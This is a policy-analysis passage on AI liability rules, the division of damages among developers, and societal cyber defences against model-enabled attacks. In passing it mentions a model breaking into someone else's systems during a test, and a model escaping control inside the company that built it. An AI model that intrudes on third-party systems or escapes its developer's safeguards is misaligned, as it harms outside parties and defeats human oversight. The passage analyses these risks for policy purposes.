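The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits a model that breaks into someone else's systems during a test, but it doesn't obviously cover an attacker who uses a model as he intends. For misuse of interchangeable models, a court would need some way to divide the damages among the developers. One option is to divide them by market share, as California did for the drug DES, but market shares are hard to establish for open-weight models.

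The Institute for Security and Technology thinks other obligations would have consequences if developers were liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. It adds that the plan it reviewed states this as a single principle and leaves others to set the standard. Victims may also be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer. Courts impose liability only after the harm, so it influences the ten developers beforehand only if they expect to pay.

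#### Defences that work whoever releases the model

Governments can also reduce total risk without assessing developers. If hospitals, banks and software makers improve their defences enough to stop half of all attacks, the risk falls from 5% to 2.5%, and no developer can evade the change by moving abroad or publishing its weights. By contrast, if all ten models are interchangeable and one developer doubles the strength of its safeguards, the risk stays at 5%.

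AI companies can contribute directly to defense. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, mostly by using its models. A waiting period that exempts security work would let defenders use a model for some weeks before it speeds up research on its successor.

To choose among defences, governments need to know where society is weak. Hospitals, water companies and other potential victims bear the cost of these defences unless the state or the AI industry pays. A levy on the computing power used for training would shift some of that cost to the companies that create the risk, and small developers would pay the least. But governments could improve defences without learning whether the total risk is still rising. These defences also help less against a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, where the company's own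 safeguards are the first protection.
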